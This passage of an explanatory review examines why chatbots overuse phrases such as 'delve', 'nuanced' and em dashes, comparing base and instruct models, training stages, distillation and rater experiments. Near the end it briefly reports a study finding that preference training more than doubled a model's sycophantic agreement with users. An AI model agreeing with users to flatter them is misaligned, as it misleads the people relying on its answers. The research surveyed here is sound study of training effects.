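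The study's strengths are that the topics match, the human articles predate ChatGPT, and Graphite has released the data. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that all the models received one fixed prompt, which didn't ask them to imitate people or avoid known signs of chatbot writing. The study therefore measures a model's default voice in web articles, where conversational catchphrases such as "You're absolutely right!" would rarely appear. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles for mannered prose, including its own.

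The total number of tells is harder to interpret, because the human text pools thousands of writers, while each model is in effect one writer following one instruction. A single human columnist compared with the same pool would also use many phrases at twice the average rate. To judge whether thousands of tells is a lot, we would need to know the total for such a columnist.

The human rate of em dash use depends heavily on the sample. Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 per thousand words. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar human average of 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. Pew Research Center counted em dashes on 490,000 web pages and found about 0.58 per thousand words in early 2023, roughly a fifth of Claude's rate. Some of the gap between the human figures may come from differences in counting, such as whether a double hyphen counts as a dash. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026),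 a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that em dashes roughly doubled in 2026, but so did en dashes, which mark ranges of numbers and have little to do with prose style. This suggested a change in typesetting, although the rise in dashes remained after a check designed to exclude that explanation.

Few academic papers have counted phrases in text from 2026 models. One of them, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), partly agrees with Graphite, finding that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol use contrasts such as "rather than" more than the Claude models do.

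EQ-Bench, a set of public benchmarks, publishes a Slop Score for creative writing and essays. According to Wu and colleagues, the score gives explicit weights to overused words, contrast constructions, and trigrams (sequences of three words). A single score makes it easy to rank models, but it could stay the same if a model used fewer overused words and more contrasts. Anyone looking for a bias in the reward would therefore need the three parts separately. A fixed list of words also goes out of date as models change. *Antislop* avoids this by profiling each model's overused patterns separately against human text.

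### Differences between developers, and turnover between versions

Catchphrases differ by developer, which bears on their cause. In Graphite's data, 65% of tells belonged to a single model family. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* found the same pattern among smaller models. They all favored "light", but Llama 3.1 8B also put "heart" in nearly half of its poems, and models in the Qwen3 family used "world" in up to 63% of theirs.

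Chatbot catchphrases also change from one version of a model to the next. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 45% of the tells found across the two. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. An October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5, which uses em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5. The newer model also dropped "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used often, but wrote "can help you" eight times as often. The number of tells fell by just 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 tend to use "via" and "beyond" in the titles of papers. In real titles, both words rose clearly above their expected frequency only from 2025.

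When a developer penalizes one catchphrase, another can become more common even if the reward for it hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot opens 60% of its replies with "Great question", 10% with "Happy to help" and the rest in other ways. If the developer penalizes "Great question" until it disappears, the probabilities of the other openings must still add up to 1. If they grow proportionally, "Happy to help" rises from 10% to 25%. A general reward for emphasis may also cause one catchphrase to replace another, but the replacement alone is weak evidence that the new phrase earns a bonus.

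The two regularities seem to point to post-training, meaning everything after the base model, rather than to changes in pretraining data, the main alternative. Newer models do learn from a web that contains more chatbot text. In Pew Research Center's sample, the frequency of a set of typical AI words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024. But if this were driving the changes, new models would probably repeat the phrases of old ones, and models from different developers would become more alike. Instead, "delve" has become less common in GPT-5's output, and most tells remain specific to one model family.

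Pretraining could still account for some of the differences between model families, since developers filter the web differently and may add different books. But it is a poor explanation for why Claude uses so few em dashes. Opus 5.5 uses 0.015 per thousand words, about a twentieth of the lowest human rate in *The Last Fingerprint*. A model that learns to predict human text will learn to write em dashes unless someone removes them from the training text.

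A more serious alternative explanation is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before the user's message. A line forbidding em dashes could change the output overnight without any training. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record the instructions, interface and time of every test. The time matters because a developer can change a model without renaming it. Xiaomi did this on 25 September 2026, when it replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service three days after launch.

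But system prompts cannot fully explain these habits. The poems came from models with downloadable weights, which researchers can run without a developer's hidden instructions, and the words they tended to use still differed by model family. *The Last Fingerprint* also found that some models kept using em dashes well above the human average under instructions meant to suppress them. It's also hard to imagine an instruction that would make a model use "need not" so often.

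Post-training is therefore the most likely source of most of the turnover. *The Last Fingerprint* also describes the differences between providers as consistent with different RLHF settings, but the counts are equally consistent with different example responses in supervised fine-tuning.

The sharp falls may not reflect raters' taste either. Druck told Franzen that developers are probably testing for well-known tells and trying to remove them, though this was a guess. If so, a count made after the correction reflects both the raters' preference and the developer's penalty. Suppose raters' choices give the em dash a bonus of 0.3 and the developer subtracts 0.5. The net reward is −0.2, and at β = 0.1 training cuts the odds of a dash to about a seventh of their former level. An outsider would infer that raters dislike em dashes, even though the raters' preference for them has not changed.

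### Human baselines after 2022

These studies all divide a rate in chatbot text by the rate in human text, and human text has become hard to find since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate that AI has written about half of new web articles since early 2025. Chatbot text in the human baseline can greatly lower the ratio. If people use a word 10 times per million words and a chatbot uses it 200 times, the true ratio is 20. If half of the supposedly human baseline came from the same chatbot, the baseline rate would be 105 and the ratio 1.9, too low to count as a tell by Graphite's rule.

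Removing the chatbot's text would not fully solve the problem, because people pick up its vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for this effect in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in an answer (*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, 2024). Using 824,634 podcast episodes, they compared each word's frequency with that of a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the level expected from this comparison in the second year after ChatGPT's release.

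They then had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because the synonyms were assigned at random, the chatbot caused the difference. The cause is less certain for speech outside the laboratory. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words across 22.1 million words of podcast speech, but no consistent change in their synonyms. They leave open whether AI was responsible.

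A recent baseline can also overstate how much a chatbot overuses a word. After mid-2024, as "delve" became notorious, its use in science and technology podcasts fell to 15% below the expected level. Compared with speakers who now avoid the word, a chatbot that used it at the old human rate would seem to overuse it.

Text from before ChatGPT avoids both problems, which is why Graphite used it, but it grows less comparable every year because language and subjects change for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2026 model's text may differ from a 2021 article simply because of when it was written. Forecasts by Holzwarth and colleagues likewise become less reliable the further they extend beyond 2022.

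### Different causes, same count

Even with a perfect baseline, counting cannot show why a phrase is common. The chatbot may have learned it from example answers during supervised fine-tuning, or preference training may have rewarded it. The two causes can make phrases equally common, so a larger sample or a better list of phrases would not distinguish them.

Counts also miss biases toward phrases that remain rare after training. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.1 to a phrase that the reference model writes in 0.01% of responses. At β = 0.1, training raises this to about 0.027%. A researcher who read 10,000 responses from each version would expect to find the phrase once before training and about three times after, and would have no reason to notice it. The same bonus would raise a phrase from 10% of responses to 23%, often enough that users would complain about it.

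## Comparing models before and after preference training

Comparing an instruct model with its base model can narrow down when a habit arose. If both overuse a word, the habit probably dates from pretraining. If only the instruct model does, the habit arose later, during supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization or some other step. OpenAI has not released the base models for recent versions of ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot run this test on them, and the evidence comes from open models.

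### The 21 focal words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first listed words that had probably spread through science because of chatbots. They compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and found about 7,300 words whose use had risen significantly. Starting from the largest increases, they skipped words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 others. ChatGPT-3.5 then summarized 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and wrote new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. This step removed words such as "mash", which had become ten times as common with no obvious link to chatbots. The list counts inflected forms separately, so its 21 entries are forms of 14 words, and four of the entries are forms of "delve".

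Juzek and Ward tested whether ChatGPT overused these words because they are common in its training text. OpenAI has not disclosed that text, so they checked four collections that resemble parts of it: PubMed, arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia, and a corpus made up mostly of news. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts and at most 3.2 times per million in any of the collections. Most of the other words showed a similar gap. But "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were more common in at least one collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so training text could still explain ChatGPT's use of those four.

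Juzek and Ward also tested a popular theory that "delve" comes from Nigerian English, or another variety spoken by the workers who rate responses. They found no variety in the International Corpus of English that used the focal words especially often. This is weak evidence against the theory, because most of the corpus's national samples contain only about a million words. PubMed authors used "delves" about 0.2 times per million words in 2020, so even a tenfold difference would be hard to detect in a sample of that size.

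To test whether a model's architecture or algorithms were responsible, they compared Llama 2 Base with Llama 2 Chat. The two share an architecture and differ mainly in fine-tuning and RLHF. Both models processed the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions, and the researchers calculated the entropy per word, which they used as a measure of surprise:

| | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
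| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model assigned slightly lower probability to ChatGPT's prose than to human prose, while the chat model assigned clearly higher probability to ChatGPT's prose. The two models had the same architecture, so the fine-tuning or the RLHF probably caused this reversal.

The chat model's entropy was lower on both kinds of text, so the evidence is the additional 0.18 drop on ChatGPT's abstracts. This additional drop was smaller in newer models, at 0.075 for Llama 3 8B and 0.062 for Llama 3.1 8B. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of surprise, because it describes how spread out a model's predictions are before the next word appears. It therefore cannot show that the chat model gave "delves" in particular a higher probability. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that some other feature of ChatGPT's prose may explain the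 difference.

### Counting words in both versions

In their 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward had Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, which produced more than two million words from each model. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

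Such a rise does not prove overuse, because the base model may have used the word too little. Juzek and Ward therefore compared the instruct model's text with the real second halves of the abstracts. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these significantly more often than the human authors did. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots.

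Some words on the list are clearly not catchphrases. "Radar" had the seventh-steepest rise, from 0.6 to 16.4 per million. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the instruct model's continuations stayed on that subject while the base model's did not. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, rose almost 18-fold. The second word on the list, "nuance" as a verb, is probably "nuanced" again, mislabelled by the software that tags parts of speech.

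These errors show two weaknesses of such counts, small numbers and clustering. A rate of 0.6 per million means the base model used a word only once or twice in the whole experiment. One more "nuanced" from the base model could have halved the word's 84-fold rise, although the instruct model's hundred or so uses leave no doubt that use of the word rose. The instruct model wrote "radar" about 36 times, but in continuations of only a few abstracts. The chi-square test Juzek and Ward used treats every occurrence as independent, so a few texts on the same subject can produce a significant difference.

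### Two metrics and six model families

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) limit the effect of one text repeating a word many times. They take one 50-word window from each continuation and record only whether the word appears in it, so a text that mentions "radar" ten times counts once at most. ℓ(w) is the share of windows containing a word w, after a small correction for rare words.

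Their first metric, the Lexical Alignment Score, subtracts the share in human text (H) from the share in a model's text (M):

$$\mathrm{LAS}(w) = \ell_M(w) - \ell_H(w)$$

A word that appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones scores 0.08. A negative score means the model underuses the word.

The second metric, the Triangulated Preference Shift, also takes account of the base model (B). It is meant to isolate the part of the instruct model's (I) overuse that was not already there:

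$$\mathrm{TPS}(w) = \min\{\ell_I - \ell_H,\ \ell_I - \ell_B\} - \max\{0,\ \ell_B - \ell_H\}$$

In the paper's example, a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the instruct model's. The instruct model's rate is 0.10 above the human rate and 0.08 above the base model's. The formula takes the smaller difference, 0.08, and subtracts the 0.02 by which the base model's rate exceeds the human rate, which leaves 0.06.

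When the base model already overuses a word, the formula simplifies to ℓ_I − 2ℓ_B + ℓ_H, so the base model's excess counts twice. If the base model in the example had used the word in 18% of windows, the score would have been −0.06, even though the instruct model used it more. A positive score for such a word therefore means that more than half of the instruct model's overuse arose after pretraining.

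Juzek and colleagues applied the metrics to continuations of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, generated by the base and instruct versions of six model families: Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5. Across all words, the instruct model was closer to human usage than its base model in five of the six families. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, this pattern reversed in four families and weakened in the others. Later training can bring a model's overall word use closer to that of humans while also making it overuse particular words.

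The largest shifts were in ordinary words. "These" had an alignment score of 0.162 across the instruct models, meaning it appeared in 16 percentage points more of their windows than of the human ones. Holzwarth and colleagues found the same word rising in published abstracts. "Furthermore" had an alignment score of 0.077 and a preference shift of 0.075. "Delve" is absent from the top of the list because the metrics subtract one share from another. A word that goes from 0.01% of windows to 0.3% has become 30 times as common, but its score is only about 0.003. The ratios in the 2025 paper give more weight to rare words and these differences give more weight to common ones, so a researcher looking for catchphrases needs both.

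The base models overused "suggest" just as much as the instruct models did, with alignment scores of 0.096 and 0.093 respectively. The word had the third-highest score among the instruct models, and comparing them only with human text would have made its overuse look like a product of later training.

The scores may exaggerate the effect of training because the researchers had every model choose the most likely next token each time to make the results reproducible. If training moves "furthermore" from second place to first at the start of a certain kind of sentence, the word goes from never appearing there to always appearing, even if its probability has barely changed. Users of a chatbot that samples words according to their probabilities would notice a much smaller difference.

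### Separating fine-tuning from preference training

The Triangulated Preference Shift compares a base model with a finished instruct model, so despite its name, it cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT. The two Llama comparisons have the same limitation.

To separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, researchers need the version of the model saved after SFT. The Allen Institute for AI publishes this version for its OLMo and Tülu 3 models, and three studies have used these versions to measure different habits. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models questions with many possible one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", and used their answers as a baseline to calculate how unexpected each training stage's answers were. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured OLMo 2's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations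 at each step, as it wrote stories. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted uses of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts.

| Measure | Model | Change from base to SFT | Change from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpectedness of one-word answers, in bits (Parikh) | OLMo 3.1 32B | −3.44 | −0.26 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | −3.07 | +0.13 |
| Branching factor (*Beyond Surface Alignment*) | OLMo 2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% |
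| | OLMo 2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% |
| "Not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters (Peng and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | +0.019 | +0.154 |

The training stage that changes a habit most depends on the habit and the model. One-word answers became conventional almost entirely during SFT, although part of that change is the model learning to answer questions. Stories lost the most variety during SFT in the smaller OLMo 2 and during DPO in the larger one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 and found that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the training data.

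The Mandarin construction is the only catchphrase in the table, and it rose more during DPO than during SFT in both models. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the English version, had argued that if preference training can inflate single words, it can inflate a whole construction, but acknowledged that this was only an inference. Peng and colleagues' counts support it, with some reservations. When they excluded answers that had hit the length limit, OLMo 2's rise during SFT became a fall. And although preference training made the construction more common in both models, ten of the 12 open models they tested used it less than half as often as it appears in human Chinese text, where the rate is 0.94 per 10,000 characters.

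Peng and colleagues also searched the preference data for an explanation. In Tülu 3's data, the construction appeared in 86 chosen responses and 75 rejected ones, out of about 272,000 pairs. In OLMo 2's, it appeared in 253 chosen and 200 rejected, out of about 377,000. The chosen responses' advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length and the share of Chinese characters. With those adjustments, the construction multiplied the odds of being chosen by 0.95 in Tülu 3 and 1.04 in OLMo 2.

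These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a bonus. For Tülu 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.33. In a fully optimized model with β at 0.1, odds of 1.33 would make the phrase about 18 times as likely, and odds of 0.67 would cut it to about a fiftieth. So few of the hundreds of thousands of pairs contain the phrase that a preference too small to detect in them could still have a large effect on the model.

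### Habits that a base model does not show

A base model can have a preference that rarely appears in its output. When Parikh asked the 105 models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, although only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Someone who compared only the base and final versions would have seen a small rise and could have attributed it to preference training, which had lowered the share.

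Parikh then examined the probabilities base models gave to about six popular answers in each of the 96 categories. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not increase this share, but in the 32B model it concentrated more probability on the favourite. Much of what looks like a new habit in an instruct model may therefore be a preference from pretraining that SFT brought out. The same could be true of "nuanced". Llama's base model hardly ever used the word when continuing human-written abstracts, but it may have been matching their style, and the experiment did not measure how it continued text written by a chatbot.

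The origin of a phrase may also depend on its position in a response, so a stock opening such as "Great question" may have a different origin from a word such as "underscore", even in the same model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage of training. Each model developed its own ways of opening and closing responses during SFT, and the two models differed in these even more by the end of training. Over the same period, their general wording became more alike, and most of the change in meaning and wording came at DPO.

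Preference training doesn't reliably remove habits that a model learned during SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked several habits that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data as the model went through DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning. The habits generally persisted, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which.

### Phrases learned from other models

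Training a model on a stronger model's output, as Tülu 3's developers did with GPT-4o, is called distillation. Lambert notes that laboratories often train a large model they never release and use its output to train others. Outsiders may therefore never have seen the model that first acquired a catchphrase.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested whether such training leaves recognizable traces. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the output of one of five larger models, and then tried to identify the teacher from the student's writing. Overall similarity between the texts barely helped. A classifier based on common sequences of four parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun, identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Sequences of one to four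 words worked nearly as well on several tasks.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also found that students reproduced their teacher's sentence patterns, across models of different sizes. The patterns remained after the researchers removed formatting labels that might have identified the teacher. Sentence patterns such as "not X, but Y" are therefore good candidates for transfer. However, the students in both studies learned from a single teacher, while a commercial chatbot usually learns from a mixture of sources and then gets further training.

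Single words could spread in the same way. When Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o-mini, "underscore" appeared 1,365 times per million words in its abstracts, compared with 8 in PubMed. A brief check of GPT-4o gave similar results. GPT-4o-mini's rate was about 11 times that of Llama 3.2 Instruct. A developer who fine-tuned a model on GPT-4o's scientific writing could therefore produce a larger rise than the one in Llama without collecting any preference judgements.

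If GPT-4o had learned the word through its own preference training, the student's catchphrase would still be evidence of a biased reward, but the bias would be in OpenAI's reward, not the student's. An outsider who tested the student's reward model might find no bonus for the word.

Phrases can also pass between models through preference data. Half of OLMo 3's main DPO data paired a larger Qwen 3 model's responses with a smaller one's, and a GPT model judged the other half. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO more than doubled the rate at which OLMo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The study did not measure wording, but DPO could teach the larger Qwen model's most frequent phrases in the same way.

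Comparing saved versions of a model cannot distinguish this kind of imitation from a judge's preference for the phrase. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure the effect of the phrase itself. Researchers would start several training runs from the same SFT model, change only the preference pairs that contain the phrase, and count how often each finished model uses it.

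## Experiments with human raters

Researchers can test directly whether people like the overused words, without access to any company's data, by showing them pairs of texts that differ mainly in these words and counting how often they choose each version. Juzek and Ward have tried this twice, and from the first attempt they mostly learned how hard the test is to design.

### The first study and the trouble with "delve"

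For their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward took short PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 write two new versions of each. For one version, they gave ChatGPT four of their 21 focal words and repeated the request until the abstract contained at least three. For the other, they banned all 21 focal words and 21 similar words. They recruited 201 people in India through the research recruitment site Prolific. Each person compared five of these pairs, mixed with ten control pairs in which neither abstract contained the words.

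Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the focal words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). While preparing the materials, Juzek and Ward had noticed that ChatGPT kept putting "delve" in the first sentence. They limited pairs with this feature to 15 of the 30 and analysed them separately. In these pairs, participants chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time, significantly more than the 50% in the control pairs. In the other 15, participants chose it about 48% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

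The design put the focal words at a disadvantage. Requiring "surpasses" in the abstract of a paper that doesn't report one thing outperforming another makes the abstract worse, so participants may have been rejecting a bad sentence rather than the word itself. The study was also too small to detect a slight preference. Each half of the pairs received about 300 ratings, which gives a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

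### The 2025 experiment

In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward let the words occur naturally. GPT-4o reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and Llama 3.2 Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from each set. The researchers kept those with 90 to 110 words. Because "delve" had become notorious, they also discarded every abstract containing any of the 21 focal words, which left 8,710.

They then scored each abstract by how much its words had risen between the base and instruct versions of Llama (the comparison described in the previous section). A word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and an abstract's LHF-Score (for "learning from human feedback") is the sum over its words:

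$$\text{LHF-Score} = \sum_i \frac{f_I(w_i) - f_B(w_i)}{10\, f_B(w_i)}$$

where f_I and f_B are the frequencies of word w_i in the instruct and base models' text. "Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, adds 1.16 to the score. "Of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002. For each set of keywords, Juzek and Ward paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps, with a few substitutions to match length. The word-rich versions scored 7.2 on average and had 105 words, and the others scored 1.7 and had 104.

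AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, all from countries where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each participant saw 20 of the 30 pairs, in random order and with random left-right placement, plus five items that checked attention or English. The researchers excluded 187 people (47%). Of these, 158 failed the attention checks, 18 repeatedly answered too fast to have read the texts, and 11 completed fewer than ten items. This left 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair.

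Participants chose the word-rich version over the other 52.4% of the time. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 1%, based on a chi-square test.

That test assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent, but they concern only 30 pairs, and preferences varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, more than three times the average effect. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and between participants. The result they report from it (z = 33.2) compares the 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. These participants probably did prefer the word-rich versions of these 30 abstracts, but it is much less certain that they would do so with a new set of 30.

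The words also may not have caused the preference. The two versions in a pair are separate texts that differ in more than these words, and the version with more of them may have other features of chatbot prose that people like. Juzek and Ward looked for such features, including sentence patterns like "It's not about X, it's about Y", and found no clear sign of them, but they don't rule them out. Some high-scoring words, such as "radar", are very unlikely to have influenced anyone's choice, and including them would weaken the measured effect. On the other hand, the researchers chose the most extreme pairs available, and two ordinary responses to a prompt would differ much less.

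The materials also limit which words the result covers. No participant saw "delves", "underscores" or "realm", because Juzek and Ward had removed them. The earlier calculation that derived the rise of "underscore" from a 52.4% preference therefore used a preference measured on other words.

### When a word becomes notorious

"Nuanced" rose so steeply in Llama that a single use adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total for a word-rich version. By selecting the widest gaps, Juzek and Ward therefore favoured pairs containing it. In those pairs, participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the rest. (For these two figures to average 52.4%, about eight of the 30 pairs must have contained "nuanced".)

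Juzek and Ward suggest that participants noticed "nuanced" and held it against the text, as the earlier participants may have done with "delve". Many people on Prolific are young and interested in technology, so they may well have heard that chatbots overuse these words. This explanation also fits the later decline of "delve" in podcast speech. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and eight pairs is a small sample. The abstracts with "nuanced" may also have been vaguer than the ones they were paired with. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking participants afterwards which words they associate with chatbots, and checking whether only those who named a word had marked down the texts containing it.

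Whatever its cause, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama uses certain words so often because raters liked them. If Meta's raters had disliked "nuanced" as much as these participants apparently did, preference training at β = 0.1 would have cut the word's odds to about a quarter of what they were. Either Meta's raters, who worked before the experiment, had not yet tired of the word, or something other than their taste made it common.

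If people do turn against a word once they recognise it, the results of these experiments soon become outdated. A dislike of "delve" among participants in 2024 is poor evidence of what raters for the first version of ChatGPT preferred. When providing new preference data, raters would penalise the catchphrases they had learned to spot and keep rewarding the ones they hadn't, which may partly explain why catchphrases change from one model version to the next.

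### Why raters might like these words

The best-known explanation for chatbot catchphrases is the raters' regional English. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024) summarizes Alex Hern's argument, published in the *Guardian* in April 2024. AI companies outsource rating work to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low, many people have excellent English, and formal writing uses a slightly different vocabulary. The raters would then have rewarded words that sounded normal to them. Juzek and Ward searched national corpora and found no support for this, but the samples were too small to settle the matter.

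Later evidence offers the idea partial support at best. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Scale AI, which supplies human raters, closed its platform to workers in Nigeria between the two releases. Chooi measured how closely the two-word sequences in each model's answers matched samples of Nigerian and American English. The two base models fell at about the same point between the two varieties. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Like formal Nigerian English, which avoids contractions, Llama 2's chat model tended to write "it is" where an American might write "it's".

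Chooi had to infer that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers, and Meta may also have changed its fine-tuning data between the two models. The two samples of English may also differ in genre. Typical sequences in the American sample include "do you" and "I was", which suggests it contains more conversation or fiction, so the measure may partly reflect formality rather than nationality. There is very little evidence on "delve" itself. Two-word sequences containing it appeared 12 times in Llama 3.1 Instruct's text and 7 times in a slightly smaller amount of Llama 2 Chat's. If Nigerian raters were behind the word, one would expect Llama 2 Chat to use it more. But the whole Nigerian sample has only five such sequences, which could come from as few as three uses, and Chooi draws no conclusion from them.

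The raters' age is another possible explanation. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward suggest that chatbots may have sped up an ordinary generational change in language by learning younger people's vocabulary and spreading it to everyone. Their participants were about 30 on average, and they leave a comparison of younger and older raters to future research.

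The third explanation is that raters in a hurry may take polished vocabulary in an unfamiliar text as a sign that the content is good. Juzek and Ward paid participants $15 an hour, while the people who rate responses for big technology companies may earn less than $2 an hour, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Raters paid so little have reason to hurry. Juzek and Ward doubt that raters saw much scientific writing. They think it more likely that raters judged academic prose in general and that the chatbot applied the resulting style to abstracts.

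The best evidence that raters rely on surface features comes from Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways that varied in length, accuracy and quality of English, and edited the answers where it had not followed instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other:

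| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct but with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of comparisons between the two. Among the experts, the short, correct answer would win about 69%. The crowd workers marked answers down slightly more for bad grammar than for several major errors. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy alone, the crowd workers still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones.

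All the crowd workers were in the United States, so judging by surface features is not limited to raters in the Global South. But Wu and Aji didn't vary vocabulary, and the strongest preference they found among crowd workers was for length. They also set no time limit and made the workers wait 20 seconds before answering. Their results make the haste explanation plausible, but the study didn't test it on catchphrases.

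Juzek and Ward may have made the effect of haste harder to detect by excluding participants who rushed or missed the attention checks. These participants are the most likely to judge a text by a few impressive words, although some of them probably clicked at random, which would have hidden any preference. Randomly giving participants 15 seconds or two minutes per pair would test whether haste causes the preference for abstracts rich in such words. If it does, the preference should be larger in the group with less time.

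### What raters reward in real preference data

Laboratory participants are only a proxy for the people whose choices train chatbots. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven existing preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of responses, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature from five pairs in which that feature was strong, and a second model checked the description on 300 other pairs. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred when length was held equal.

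Raters' tastes depended heavily on the dataset. Jokes and an informal tone helped a response on Reddit and on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. Flippant jokes hurt a response in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, and an informal tone hurt it more than any other feature compared in PRISM, which concentrates on contentious subjects. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may learn from raters with conflicting tastes.

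Most of the features concern content, tone or layout, but a few are close to catchphrases. In HH-RLHF, a stock closing question such as "Anything else?" was associated with an 8-point higher win rate. If this means that responses with the question won 54% of the time, the reward bonus is about 0.16, and training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the question by about five. Good wishes made no difference in the same dataset. Leaving out pleasantries was associated with a 5-point gain on LMArena, as was avoiding the phrase "As an AI" in PRISM. These are correlations, and closing questions may just be more common in answers that are more complete or more polite.

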